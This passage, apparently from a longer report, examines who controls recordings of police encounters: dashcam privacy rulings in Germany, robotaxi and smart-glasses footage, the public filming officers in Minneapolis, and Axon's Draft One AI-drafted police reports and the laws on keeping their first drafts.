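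In 2007 the Supreme Court had to decide whether Harris could take his case to a jury. At that stage judges normally accept the version of disputed facts that favours the person resisting dismissal. Eight justices made an exception because they had watched the dashcam video. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that it discredited Harris's account so thoroughly that no reasonable jury could believe him. The Court posted the video online and said it was happy to let the tape "speak for itself". Justice John Paul Stevens thought the same tape supported Harris.

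Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, tested the Court's claim. They drew 1,347 Americans from an online panel, gave them a list of facts both sides accepted, and showed them a six-minute version of the chase. The viewers then rated statements about it on a six-point scale.

About 75% agreed that the danger Harris posed justified ramming him, and 74% thought he was more to blame than the police. But 45% agreed that the chase hadn't been worth the danger to the public and that police should have tried to arrest him later.

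White viewers rated how justified the force was at 4.55 out of 6 on average, and Black viewers at 3.51, almost exactly the midpoint of the scale. Republicans averaged 4.82 and Democrats 4.07. Only about 6% of the sample was Black, roughly 80 people, so the estimate of the racial gap is less precise than it looks. Stevens had suggested that older people, who learned to drive on two-lane roads, would find Harris's driving less alarming, but the study found no sign of this.

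Kahan and colleagues attribute the differences to people's tendency to see facts in ways that fit their group's values. That is plausible, but race, politics, income and the other characteristics they measured together accounted for no more than about 14% of the variation in any answer. People with similar backgrounds also disagreed a great deal. The result is still awkward for the Court, because it said that no reasonable juror could side with Harris, not just that most wouldn't, and about a quarter of these viewers sided with him on the central question.

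In a later experiment, *They Saw a Protest*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues showed viewers the same video of a demonstration, telling half that it was against abortion and half that it was against the military's restrictions on gay service members. Viewers' judgments of whether the protesters had blocked and threatened people depended on their own values and on what they thought the protest was about. A caption or a police press release could similarly affect how people judge footage of a traffic stop.

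### Body camera or dashcam?

The camera's position also affects how viewers judge officers' intent. Turner, Caruso and colleagues (2019), in *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage*, ran eight experiments with about 2,100 participants in total. In the first, 250 people watched real police incidents filmed by either a body camera or a dashcam. They rated how intentional the officers' actions were, averaging 5.10 for body camera footage and 5.61 for dashcam footage.

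Those videos could have differed in other ways, so the researchers also staged a scene of one person bumping into another and filmed it from both positions at once. Viewers again saw less intent in the body-camera version, probably because a body camera hardly shows the person wearing it. When the researchers made new clips in which the wearer's arms or feet were visible, the difference disappeared. Asking viewers to imagine themselves in the wearer's place had no detectable effect.

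The last experiment most closely resembled a court case. The researchers gave 203 people eligible for jury service in Illinois a police report about an officer who knocked on a car window and startled the driver, who then crashed. Some participants also watched a video.

| What participants had | Average rating of the officer's intent | Would indict for assault |
|---|---|---|
| Report only | 2.10 | 73% |
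| Report and body-camera video | 3.09 | 49% |
| Report and dashcam video | 3.63 | 71% |

These results are hard to interpret. People who saw the body-camera video judged the officer's actions more intentional than did people who only read the report, yet were less willing to indict. Turner and colleagues hadn't predicted this and could only guess at the reason. Their participants also watched without sound and decided alone, whereas real grand jurors discuss a case.

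The results comparing the two cameras are more consistent than those comparing video with no video. If a department has both recordings of the driver's stop and releases only the body camera recording, viewers may judge the officer more leniently than if they had seen both.

### A collision in Magdeburg

The driver may have her own dashcam. It would probably miss the officer at her window, but its microphone might pick up the order. She would hold the recording herself and so avoid most of the problems of getting footage from the police, but she would also be filming everyone else on the road.

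Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, dealt with that conflict in its *Urteil vom 15. Mai 2018* (2018). Two cars collided in Magdeburg in 2014 while turning left side by side, and each driver said the other had left his lane. A passenger couldn't say exactly where the car had been, and an expert thought both accounts were technically possible. One driver had a dashcam video, but the lower courts refused to look at it and left him to bear half of his €2,740 loss.

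The Bundesgerichtshof agreed that the recording was unlawful. The camera regularly ran for about four hours at a time and filmed large numbers of people who had nothing to do with any accident. The driver didn't need continuous recording to prove his case, because a camera can store a short clip when a sensor detects a collision or hard braking. The court warned that if many cars recorded continuously, someone could combine the footage to trace people's movements.

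The court nevertheless ruled that the lower court had to watch the 40-second clip. German law does not automatically ban unlawfully obtained evidence in civil cases, so judges weigh the interests on each side. The other driver had been on a public road where anyone could see him, and traffic accidents happen so fast that witnesses are often unreliable. The clip could also have helped him if it had shown that the camera's owner was at fault. The court thought that regulators should protect the passers-by with fines, rather than courts excluding the clip.

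If the court had excluded the video, it would have had to decide the case without the best evidence of what happened. It acknowledged that admitting such videos could encourage people to use dashcams, and this may seem to invite them to record unlawfully and benefit from it. But the driver could still face a fine.

The ruling is less helpful to someone with a recording of a conversation. The court stressed that German law protects the spoken word more strongly than a car's movements on a public road. Using a secret recording of someone's speech requires a reason beyond wanting evidence for a civil claim, such as a situation resembling self-defence. An AI assistant's recording of what people say in a car is more like a secret recording of speech than dashcam footage.

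### Thirty seconds or three minutes

The European Union's GDPR began to apply ten days after the ruling. German regulators have kept the same basic distinction and worked out more of the details, particularly about loop recording, in which a camera continually overwrites its oldest footage.

Recording in a loop doesn't by itself make a dashcam lawful. Many cameras overwrite old footage only when the memory card is full, so they hold many hours of driving. *Dashcams im Straßenverkehr*, guidance from LfD Niedersachsen, the data-protection regulator in the German state of Lower Saxony, treats this as unlawful.

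| What the camera does | The regulator's position |
|---|---|
| Records the whole trip until the card is full | Unlawful, with fines typically around €500 |
| Holds the last 30 seconds and saves them after a crash or when the driver presses a button | No penalty |
| Saves a clip after hard braking, but there was no accident | The driver must delete it promptly, within days |
| Starts whenever something moves near the parked car | Movement alone is not a good enough reason |

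The 30 seconds are a practical concession, because nobody can press a button before an accident they don't expect. LfD Sachsen-Anhalt's *Dashcam und Datenschutz*, from the neighbouring state where the Magdeburg collision happened, allows between 30 seconds and at most three minutes of footage from before an incident.

Drivers are also supposed to tell the people they film who is recording and why, which is difficult from a moving car. The Lower Saxony regulator has accepted car signs that show a short web address, and it usually doesn't fine a private person for a first, unintentional failure to give notice. Publishing the video is riskier, and someone who earns money from dashcam videos online can face a five-figure fine. PPC Land reported that in August 2024 an administrative court in Schleswig-Holstein also applied the GDPR to a YouTuber who filmed his drives with a camera on his car roof.

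LfD Niedersachsen's *Bußgelder in Höhe von 705.000 Euro nach DSGVO in Niedersachsen* (2026) lists private individuals with dashcams among those fined in 2025 under these rules. The regulator also sometimes finds that the camera's owner has committed an offence, such as driving through a red light, and reports serious cases. A long recording can therefore hurt the person who made it, much as the question about the two beers could hurt the driver. A short loop would protect her as well as the people around her.

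### When the car company has the video

A robotaxi passenger owns neither the car nor the recording. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs driverless taxis with 29 external cameras each, according to Techdirt's *Waymo Tells Cops*. Waymo (2026) says in its privacy policy that it collects data through its vehicles' cameras and sensors.

404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car* describes how Los Angeles police obtained video from a nearby Waymo after a human driver hit a pedestrian and fled. They posted it on YouTube in April 2025 to ask for help identifying the driver. The police had a warrant, according to Criminal Legal News. That use is hard to object to, but the same cameras also film people at protests and outside clinics. When protesters in Los Angeles vandalised Waymo cars later that year, some apparently feared that police would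 use the cars' video against them. Michigan Public (2026) says there is no evidence that this happened.

Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has said the company will challenge, limit or reject police requests that lack valid legal process. Gizmodo's *Waymo Says You're Not Getting Its Footage Without a Warrant* makes the promise sound stricter than it is, because Mawakana gave both warrants and court orders as examples of valid legal process. It's difficult to check how often Waymo hands over video because Google's figures combine Waymo with all of Google's other services. Across all of them, Google reported nearly 290,000 government requests for user data in the first half of 2025 and disclosed something in more than 80% of cases.

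The company can also report passengers to the police. In July 2026, a Waymo in San Mateo, California, alerted police to two 15-year-old passengers who were allegedly drinking and firing water-bead guns, then waited in a parking lot until officers arrived, according to Petrow-Cohen (2026). FindLaw reported that the police said they would wait for Waymo's video before deciding on charges. The same video might have been the teenagers' best evidence if they had wanted to complain about how the officers treated them, but they would have had to ask the company that reported them for it.

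Video from a Waymo car might be easier to subpoena than a ChatGPT log. Video from a company's own cameras is probably the company's record rather than a customer's stored communication, so the Stored Communications Act is unlikely to block a civil subpoena for it. For the same reason, the Act is unlikely to stop Waymo from voluntarily giving the video to the police, so whether it does depends more on the company's policy than it would for chats.

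Some carmakers leave the recording with the owner. Tesla's built-in dashcam normally saves video to a drive plugged into the car, and the owner can keep the last few minutes by tapping the screen or, if that setting is on, honking the horn. Police then have to seek the video from the owner, which can still cause the owner trouble. In 2024, officers in Oakland, California, sought warrants to tow parked Teslas that might have filmed a crime.

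### An assistant that is always listening

Almost everything an AI agent records when it listens or watches all day is useless as evidence and private to someone, as with the dashcam in Magdeburg. OpenAI's 30-day limit on live voice clips has no exception for the few that are useful as evidence, so the driver's audio was deleted on the same schedule as the rest.

A design based on the German rules would hold the last minute or so of recording on the user's device and continually overwrite it. If the user pressed save, the device would keep that minute and continue recording until she stopped it. She would then keep the clip for as long as the dispute might last, which could be two years or more if she might sue. The provider would never receive anything the user didn't save, so neither the police nor the city's lawyers could get that material from it.

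Choosing the loop length is harder for an assistant than for a dashcam. A driver knows immediately that she has had a crash, but the driver in the traffic stop didn't learn that the number of orders mattered until 11 weeks later, which is longer than any sensible loop. She would have needed to save the log when she saw the patrol car's lights, before anything had gone wrong, and a voice command would have been safer than reaching for a phone in front of an officer.

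The assistant could save the recording automatically when it detected a siren. That would help users who are too frightened to remember to save it, but it would also save a clip whenever an ambulance passed. A reasonable compromise is to follow the rule for hard braking, where the device saves the clip automatically and deletes it after a few days unless the user keeps it. Speech alone shouldn't trigger an automatic save, just as movement near a parked car isn't enough to trigger a dashcam in Lower Saxony.

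A user who controls the save button can keep the officer's rudeness and leave out her own. Saving a fixed period before each press reduces this problem, because she can't choose where the clip begins. Her passenger still hasn't agreed to be recorded, and in some places recording the passenger's voice without consent would be illegal, however short the loop. A light or a spoken notice would at least let people know when the device starts to save.

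Chicago's police officers could silence their own dashboard camera recordings, and often did. Officials shouldn't have the same control over an agent that a public body runs. If a benefits office uses an agent to listen to interviews with claimants, the official in the room shouldn't be able to switch it off without leaving a trace. The system should record when the agent stopped, for how long and on whose instruction, and someone outside the office should be able to read that record. The record needn't include anything said in the interview, and the claimant could use it to show that ten minutes were missing.

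## Phone and AI-glasses recordings of officers by the public

If the driver's passenger had filmed the stop on a phone, the driver would have a recording that neither the department nor OpenAI controlled. Bystanders made such recordings of a killing in Minneapolis in January 2026, and within hours their videos had contradicted the federal government's account. But federal agencies kept most of the other evidence for months, and in September local prosecutors were still deciding whether to charge anyone.

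### The case for watching back

Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003), in *Sousveillance*, set out the theory behind this kind of filming. They started from the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison where guards could watch any inmate at any time without the inmate knowing. People who might be watched tend to obey, and the three researchers saw the same effect in shops and streets full of cameras. They proposed giving the people being watched cameras of their own. They doubted that privacy rules would be as effective, because such rules leave the recordings with organisations that the people filmed have little power over.

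The best-known recording of police by a member of the public is George Holliday's 1991 video of Los Angeles officers beating Rodney King. It led to a state trial in which the jury convicted none of the officers. A federal jury convicted two of them in 1993.

In 2001 Mann and his students wore cameras and display screens around the shopping district of a large Canadian city to see how people would react. Passers-by rarely minded. Shop staff and guards often did, especially in places with many cameras of their own, such as casinos and jewellers. They usually relented if the wearer seemed unable to control the camera, for instance because an employer required it. An officer might object less to an AI assistant that records automatically than to a phone held up at the car window. But these were street performances with no counts or comparison group, and shop staff don't have an officer's power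 to arrest.

In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the science-fiction writer David Brin argued more broadly that officials should be as visible as everyone else. He thought cameras would spread whatever the law said, and that privacy laws would restrain ordinary people more than powerful ones. He imagined two cities with cameras on every lamp post, one where only the police can see the pictures and another where everyone can, and where citizens can also look in on the police station.

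The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in 2008 that equal access to information doesn't give people equal power. An officer who sees a driver's identification can check it against police databases and detain her, but she gains very little from seeing the officer's. Mann and colleagues similarly warned that universal watching might "only serve the ends of the existing dominant power structure". Brin replied that people can restrain the powerful only if they can see what the powerful do. His argument is a good reason to film officials, but it doesn't show that filming is enough to restrain them.

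### The killings of Renée Good and Alex Pretti

On January 7, 2026, ICE agent Jonathan Ross shot and killed Renée Good, a 37-year-old mother of three, in her car in Minneapolis. According to Newsweek's *Race against clock to serve ice agent in Renée good killing* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security said that she had "weaponized her vehicle" and that Ross had fired in self-defence. Her partner, Rebecca Good, was filming nearby. Bystanders' videos showed the car turning away from Ross as he fired, but it was less clear whether the car had touched him.

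Ross had also been filming on his own phone, and two days later a conservative Minnesota news site published his video. Vice President JD Vance said it showed that Ross's life had been in danger. Others pointed out that on the video Good calmly told Ross she wasn't angry with him. As with the car chase in *Scott v. Harris*, people drew opposite conclusions from the same footage.

The videos of the second killing were harder to dispute. On January 24 Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse, was filming federal agents on a Minneapolis street. He stepped between an agent and a woman the agent had pushed, and several agents wrestled him to the ground. Two of them shot him. The department said he had approached officers with a handgun, and Stephen Miller, a senior White House adviser, called him a domestic terrorist.

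Pretti had a gun and a permit to carry it, but videos showed a phone in his hand. They also showed an agent taking the gun from his hip about a second before another agent opened fire. Two agents fired ten shots in five seconds. Within days President Trump said he didn't believe Pretti had meant to assassinate anyone, and moved the Border Patrol commander, who had defended the shooting, out of Minnesota. Neither would probably have happened so quickly without the videos.

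The federal government had nearly all the other evidence, including body-camera footage from at least four angles and Pretti's own phone. Minnesota's investigators spent almost six months trying to get that evidence.

| Date in 2026 | What happened to the evidence |
|---|---|
| January 24 | Federal officials keep state investigators away from the scene of Pretti's death, despite a judge's warrant. A federal judge orders the government to preserve the evidence. |
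| February 2 | The judge lifts the order, finding that federal investigators are unlikely to destroy or alter evidence. |
| February 13 | The FBI tells the state it will share nothing about Pretti's death. |
| February 18 | The county's chief prosecutor, Mary Moriarty, files formal requests for evidence about Pretti and a third shooting. |
| March 24 | State and county authorities sue for evidence from all three shootings. |
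| July 13 | Moriarty announces that federal investigators have handed over the evidence on Good and Pretti. |

The February requests, which Klasfeld (2026) reported, follow a procedure federal agencies set for outsiders who want agency records or testimony. If an agency refuses, the outsider has to go to court.

Bargaining may have done more than the lawsuit to get the evidence released. In the third shooting, on January 14, ICE agent Christian Castro fired through the front door of a home and hit Julio Cesar Sosa-Celis in the thigh. State prosecutors charged Castro with assault and falsely reporting a crime. According to the Associated Press' *Minnesota prosecutors obtain long withheld evidence in investigation into protest shooting deaths* (2026), federal officials asked in June for the state's evidence against him, and the state offered to share it if they shared theirs on the Good and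 Pretti shootings. The next month, the state received hard drives containing witness statements and body-camera video, along with Good's damaged car. Moriarty wouldn't say why the federal government had changed its position, but Minnesota had evidence to trade, which a family with only a phone video would not have had.

Castro also faces a federal indictment for making false statements, according to Raw Story's *DOJ turns on its own ICE agent after a shooting* (2026), which cites The New York Times. In February, ICE had said that video evidence suggested two of its officers had lied under oath about that shooting.

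The investigations of the two deaths have moved more slowly. *Decision on Charging Renee Good and Alex Pretti's Killers Looms* (Sledge, 2026) described the pending charging decision as an issue in the election for county prosecutor. In October, *Minneapolis ICE shootings* (Blume, 2026) reported that the investigations were "far from over". Good's family sued Ross and six other current or former officials on October 1. By November 24, court records showed that three of the seven defendants, not including Ross, had been served. The family has until December 30 to serve him, and the judge can extend the deadline.

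Pretti's father told reporters in August that "the videos are pretty clear" but that the family wanted accountability (MPR News, *Alex Pretti's parents, sister call for accountability*, 2026). The July handover went to prosecutors. His parents were still asking federal authorities for evidence at the end of October (Keller and Thompson, *Alex Pretti's parents call on feds to share evidence*, 2026).

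George Floyd's killing in the same city in 2020 supports Schneier's point. Minneapolis police first announced that Floyd had died after a "medical incident". Darnella Frazier, then 17, had filmed the killing, and within a year a state jury convicted the officer, Derek Chauvin, of murder. State prosecutors ran that case and had the officers' body-camera footage. The videos of Pretti's killing may be just as clear, but his killers worked for the federal government, which held the evidence and has suggested that state prosecutors have no jurisdiction over its officers.

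### The right to film police

Most federal appeals courts have held that the First Amendment protects people who film police in public. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on it.

In 2007 Simon Glik used his phone to film officers arresting a man on Boston Common, because he thought they were using too much force. The officers arrested him for illegal wiretapping. In *Glik v. Cunniffe* (2011) an appeals court held that he had a clearly established right to film. Whether the right was clearly established decides many of these cases, because qualified immunity protects officers from paying damages when the law was unclear.

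In *Fields v. City of Philadelphia* (2017), one officer had handcuffed a student who photographed police outside a party, and another had pinned a legal observer against a pillar while she tried to film an arrest. The court recognised the right to record police, but held that the officers were immune from damages because the right hadn't been clear enough at the time. Both people could still continue their claims against the city.

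In *Irizarry v. Yehia* (2022), the court held that Abade Irizarry could sue an officer who obstructed his filming without arresting anyone. Irizarry was recording a drink-driving stop in Colorado when the officer stood in front of his camera and shone a flashlight into it. The officer then drove a patrol car at him and sounded its air horn.

These people were all watching someone else's encounter with the police. The closest case to the driver's is *Sharpe v. Winterville Police Department* (2023), about a passenger in North Carolina who streamed a traffic stop live on Facebook. An officer tried to grab his phone and said the police would take it if he livestreamed again. The appeals court held that livestreaming a stop is protected speech, but it gave the town a chance to show that a ban was necessary for officers' safety. The officer had immunity. So a passenger who films quietly and keeps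 the video on the phone probably has stronger legal protection than one who broadcasts the officer's location.

The right to record officers doesn't include a right to interfere with them. Officers can order people to step back, and disputes are usually about how far. In 2022, Arizona made it a crime to film police from within eight feet after a warning, but a federal court struck the law down.

The right to record officers was weakest in Minnesota, where it mattered most in January. The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit, which includes Minnesota, protected filming in a public park in 2021. In 2023 it gave immunity to St. Louis officers accused of tear-gassing legal observers, because a right to watch and record police hadn't been clearly established there in 2015. Suing federal agents is even harder, because the main civil-rights statute covers state and local officials, and in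 2022 the Supreme Court refused to let people claim damages from federal officers for First Amendment retaliation.

Recording sound is subject to separate rules. Federal law and most states allow someone to record a conversation if one participant consents, and that participant can be the person recording. About a dozen states, including California and Pennsylvania, generally require everyone's consent, though often only for conversations people reasonably expect to be private. An officer giving orders at a roadside has a weak claim to privacy, but a passenger whispering in the back seat has a stronger one. One-party consent doesn't cover a recorder that keeps running after its owner has left the room, because nobody still talking has agreed to be recorded.

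### When an officer takes the phone

In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously held that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. They can still seize the phone and hold it while they apply for a warrant. Police can therefore keep a phone with the only copy of a video on it for months without violating *Riley*.

An officer can also ignore the rule. In 2010 Christopher Sharp filmed Baltimore police arresting a woman at a racecourse. Officers took his phone and returned it with his videos deleted, including ones of his young son. The city paid $250,000 to settle his lawsuit, but the settlement didn't restore the videos.

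Automatic upload guards against both problems. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) built an app that did this, Mobile Justice, which its state branches introduced from 2014. The app sent a copy of each video to the local branch, so the recording could survive even if an officer broke the phone. It could also alert other users to a police stop nearby. But users were relying on an organisation that might not take up their case and that could receive a subpoena for their videos. The ACLU has since discontinued the app.

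Ordinary cloud backup may not protect a recording, because it often starts only after the recording ends and may wait for a Wi-Fi connection. If someone deletes a video from a phone that uses iCloud Photos, the service also deletes it from the user's other devices and keeps it in a recovery folder for about 30 days. An officer with the unlocked phone could empty that folder too. A separate copy that remains when the video is deleted from the phone is safer.

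Uploading the video also gives the provider a copy, with the same legal consequences as a chat log. Police who can't unlock the driver's phone could take a warrant to the company that stores her backup. End-to-end encryption largely prevents this because the company can't read the files, but it also means nobody can recover the video if she loses her keys.

Livestreaming is the fastest way to get a recording off a phone. In July 2016, a police officer shot Philando Castile during a traffic stop in a suburb of St. Paul, Minnesota. His girlfriend, Diamond Reynolds, streamed the aftermath on Facebook from the passenger seat. Police took her phone, but thousands of people had already seen the video. It then disappeared from Facebook for about an hour, which the company blamed on a technical glitch.

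### Evidence that platforms take down

The removal is often deliberate and permanent. In 2020 Human Rights Watch checked the social media posts that its reports had cited as evidence of abuses since 2007, and found that 619 of 5,396, about 11%, were gone. Uploaders may have deleted some of them, but the count also excluded posts that disappeared before researchers could cite them. By 2020 Facebook's software was removing most terrorist material before any user reported it, so some videos probably disappeared before an investigator could see them.

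Courts can use such videos as evidence. In 2017 the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for Mahmoud al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, based partly on execution videos posted on social media.

Footage of killings can serve as propaganda and distress the families of the dead, so platforms have good reasons to take it down. Human Rights Watch wanted an independent archive where investigators could apply to see removed material, but it didn't ask platforms to leave everything online. Without such an archive, investigators have to ask the platform, and The Gambia's experience with Facebook shows that this can produce little.

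Archives outside social media platforms can also become less accessible. In October 2025, 404 Media reported that Apple had removed Eyes Up from its app store. The app collected videos of immigration agents so that people could use them as evidence later. Its website stayed online, but the removal made the archive harder for iPhone users to reach. Posting a recording of an officer on social media can publicize it, but it is safer to keep the original file somewhere else.

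### Glasses and pendants

To record an officer with a phone, a person has to take it out of a pocket, and the officer may mistake it for a weapon. Smart glasses avoid this problem because the camera already points where the wearer looks.

Meta's glasses, sold under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands, take photos and record video clips a few minutes long. The clips go to the wearer's phone, but if the wearer asks the built-in assistant about something in view, the image goes to Meta's servers. By default, Meta also keeps recordings of what people say to the assistant for up to a year. In 2025 it removed the setting that let users prevent this while still using voice commands. A driver who filmed a traffic stop might therefore hold the video herself, but if she also asked the glasses "what does his badge say?", she would leave a record with Meta.

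Recording pendants and wristbands capture speech for hours and turn it into searchable notes. Some also keep the audio, which could settle a dispute over whether an officer gave one order or two. Bee, which Amazon bought in 2025, transcribes speech and discards the audio, so its owner has only a software transcript of what the officer said. Limitless kept the audio, but Meta bought the company in December 2025, stopped selling its pendant and ended the service in the European Union, Britain and several other places. Customers there had about two weeks to export their recordings.

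Bystanders have little way of knowing about any of this. Meta's glasses show a small white light while filming, which is easy to miss in sunlight, and 404 Media reported in 2025 that a hobbyist was disabling the light for about $60. A recording pendant can pass for jewellery. Meta advises wearers to stop if someone objects, but it can't make them. A person who doesn't want to be recorded can walk away or ask the wearer to stop, but the driver's passenger couldn't have walked away from a police stop.

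Officials can wear AI glasses too. In June 2025 a Border Patrol agent wore Meta's glasses at an immigration raid in Los Angeles, according to 404 Media. If an agent films with personal glasses, the video may never enter the agency's records. A complainant would then have as much trouble finding it as the driver has with the officer's private ChatGPT account.

### The privacy objection and the replies to it

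Someone who films an arrest records a few minutes of a public event, while someone who wears a recorder all day also captures a neighbour's kitchen, a clinic waiting room and a friend talking about her divorce. None of those people has power over the wearer, so the argument for watching officials doesn't apply to them. The recordings may also help the authorities. Police investigating a protest could seek recordings from everyone who wore a device there, and would get pictures of people who had deliberately left their phones at home.

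Face recognition makes this worse. In 2024 two Harvard students connected Meta's glasses to a face-search website and other online tools, and could find strangers' names and home addresses within a minute or two. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was planning to let its glasses identify people. The government already has stronger tools. Days after Pretti's death, Homeland Security began an operation against groups opposed to the immigration crackdown. Its agents used the face-recognition company Clearview AI to compile files on activists. Agents could use protest videos that people post to hold them to account to add to these files.

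People who appear in a video can also become targets, and so can people mistaken for them. After Good's death, internet users asked AI tools to remove the mask from the agent in bystander footage. The tools generated a fictitious face, which circulated with a false name. Strangers then abused two men named Steve Grove, neither of whom was involved in the shooting. One was a gun-shop owner in Missouri, and the other was the publisher of Minnesota's largest newspaper.

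One response is to record less, using a short loop like the one German regulators accept in dashcams. This would keep the encounter with the officer but not the footage of the clinic. A loop suits a traffic stop better than a scene like the one where Pretti died, in which federal agents went from shoving people to shooting in under half a minute. Observers who go out to film agents should probably record continuously and delete unrelated footage afterwards.

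People who film officers can also blur bystanders' faces before publishing. During the protests over Floyd's death in 2020, the messaging app Signal added a tool that blurs faces on the user's phone. As with body-camera footage, blurring won't hide everyone's identity. The person filming should blur a copy and keep the original, since investigators may need to find the witnesses. Officers' faces and badge numbers should stay visible. ProPublica used government records to name the two agents who shot Pretti. If they had stayed anonymous, his family would have found it harder to sue them.

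The most promising reply is to restrict what people and companies may do with a recording, not the filming itself. Illinois requires companies to get consent before collecting a scan of someone's face, and people can sue if they don't. A similar rule for glasses would let the driver film the officer but stop Meta from naming everyone on the pavement. European law goes further. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that a home security camera covering a public street fell outside the exemption for household activities, so someone who wears a camera around town may also have to follow data-protection law.

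Such rules are easier to enforce against Meta than against an anonymous user of a foreign face-search site, and they limit the government's own searches only if they also apply to the police. A law that stopped the public from identifying agents but let agents keep identifying protesters would make Minneapolis like the first of Brin's two cities, where only the police have access to the cameras.

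## Police reports drafted by AI and the records behind them

A video from the passenger's phone would give the driver her own record of the stop. A court would also see the officer's report, which AI may have drafted. Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to US police, sells Draft One, a program that turns a camera's audio into a report. If the officer's report is wrong, the driver may need the AI's log, which the police department controls.

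### From audio to report

According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), when an officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads to Axon's evidence system, which transcribes it. Five minutes later, the officer can request a draft. The officer selects the recordings, enters the type of incident and the level of charge, and chooses a length of up to about 800 words. The officer can also speak or type extra details for the software to include.

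Draft One works from the transcript and doesn't analyse the video. If the transcript lacks something the report needs, the draft leaves a marked gap for the officer to fill. Axon therefore advises officers to say aloud what they see during a call. This gives the software more information, but it also puts the officer's opinions into the transcript. If the officer mutters "she's not listening to me" at the driver's window, the draft may present her refusal as a fact.

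The officer then has to correct the draft and sign a statement that it matches their own recollection. A department can also require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words, or to delete absurd sentences that the software inserts, such as one about a spy network of trained squirrels. Moving words around counts as a change, so these settings can show that an officer edited the draft but not that they checked it against the recording. By default, Draft One is unavailable for felonies and arrests, so an officer could probably use it for the driver's stop.

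In May 2026 the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues published a test of AI-drafted police reports. According to the ACLU, 92 senior officers reviewed 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, and did no better than a coin flip at identifying the AI ones. A department therefore can't rely on supervisors to notice them. The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The officers rated the AI reports less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to the 36th, but accuracy was one of five measures and the result was only modestly significant (p = 0.038), so it could be chance. The ratings also reflect only how accurate the reports seemed to the officers.

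SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) describes an AI-drafted police report from Heber City, Utah, in which an officer turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. An officer would immediately delete an error that obvious, but might not notice "twice" where the recording supports only "once".

### The missing first draft

A July 2025 EFF investigation, based on police records and Axon's manuals, found that Draft One didn't save the text it first produced or any of the officer's edits. Officers in departments that used another company's records system pasted the finished text into it, and the draft disappeared when they closed the browser tab. Axon's logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not which words came from the software.

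Some departments couldn't list their AI-drafted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that these reports weren't searchable. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, was able to find more than 3,000 from about four months because it required each one to include a sentence naming Draft One. When police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to answer a similar request, Axon exported the data for them from its internal tracking.

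An Axon product manager said the company left out draft storage deliberately, because it didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches for our customers". A colleague added that nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save every draft. Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* quotes a similar statement from Axon that only the final report has traditionally been saved and open to disclosure.

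EFF replied that a Draft One report has two authors, and this is the better argument. An officer's half-finished sentences usually reveal little, but an AI draft is a complete account of the incident that the witness didn't write. Axon has some reason to worry that a defence lawyer could use trivial edits to attack an honest officer, but a prosecutor can explain a harmless edit to a jury, while nobody can examine a deleted draft.

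In a June 2025 notice to customers, Axon (2025) said that its process kept some information about officers' edits by comparing the AI draft with the submitted report and storing the results. Those results might interest a defence lawyer, but they don't replace the draft.

Suppose the audio of the driver's stop contains one order and the officer's signed report lists two. The recording can show that the report is wrong, but the driver needs the AI draft to find out how the error got there.

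| First draft | What the log shows | Likely source of the second order |
|---|---|---|
| One order | Anything | The officer added it while editing |
| Two orders | The officer gave no extra details | The software added it and the officer missed it |
| Two orders | The officer gave extra details | Either of them |
| Not kept | Anything | Impossible to tell |

If a police report describes an order the officer never gave, the officer may have lied or may have carelessly missed an error by the software that drafted it. A software error could also affect reports about other drivers. If the department hasn't kept the AI draft, a dishonest officer can blame the software. In the driver's criminal case, losing the draft because of the product's ordinary settings probably wouldn't count as bad faith under the *Arizona v. Youngblood* test for lost evidence.

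The third row is a problem even when a department keeps the draft. Axon logs whether an officer spoke or typed extra details, but doesn't store the words. An officer could tell the software that there were two orders, and the claim would appear in a document labelled as AI-generated. Keeping the officer's words would solve this, and they might be more useful than the draft because they are closer to what the officer remembered.

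Axon has since changed the product. It announced a feature for December 2025 that lets US departments keep the original draft, and its guide now describes a report listing Draft One use across a department. The draft-saving feature is off by default and doesn't save the officer's later edits. A department can also choose to have drafts deleted along with the related video. If it deletes routine footage after 60 days, it could lose the draft while the police report remains on file. Axon tells departments not to use that setting if they must keep reports longer than footage.

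### The laws in Utah and California

Utah was the first state to require police to disclose that AI had helped write a report. Its law took effect on May 7, 2025 (BillTrack50, 2025). California followed with SB 524, which the governor signed in October 2025 and which took effect on January 1, 2026. Counsel Stack's *California § 13663* (2025) has the full text.

| | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|
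| Notice in the report | Yes | Yes, naming each AI program |
| What the officer certifies | They reviewed it for accuracy | They reviewed it and the facts are true |
| First AI draft | No duty to keep it | Kept as long as the final report |
| Audit trail | Not required | Who used the AI, and which recordings |
| AI covered | Generative AI in general | Tools that draft from camera recordings or an officer's dictation |

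California's public defenders sponsored SB 524. The president of PORAC, a police union federation, told KVPR (2025) that the original bill would have made departments keep every AI-generated version of a report, creating work for short-staffed forces and "broad liability". Legislators limited the requirement to the first draft. That is a reasonable compromise, because comparing the first draft with the signed report shows most of what the officer changed.

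California's definition of AI is a bigger weakness. It covers tools that draft from recordings or work from dictation, and a court could decide that it doesn't cover the officer in the driver's case, who typed questions into a personal ChatGPT account. Utah's law has no such limit, so the report would need a disclaimer if ChatGPT wrote part of it, but the department wouldn't have to keep the chat. Neither law binds federal agents. In the Chicago immigration case, Judge Sara Ellis noted that body-camera footage showed an agent asking ChatGPT to write a report from a short description and some images. She thought this might help explain why agents' reports didn't match the footage.

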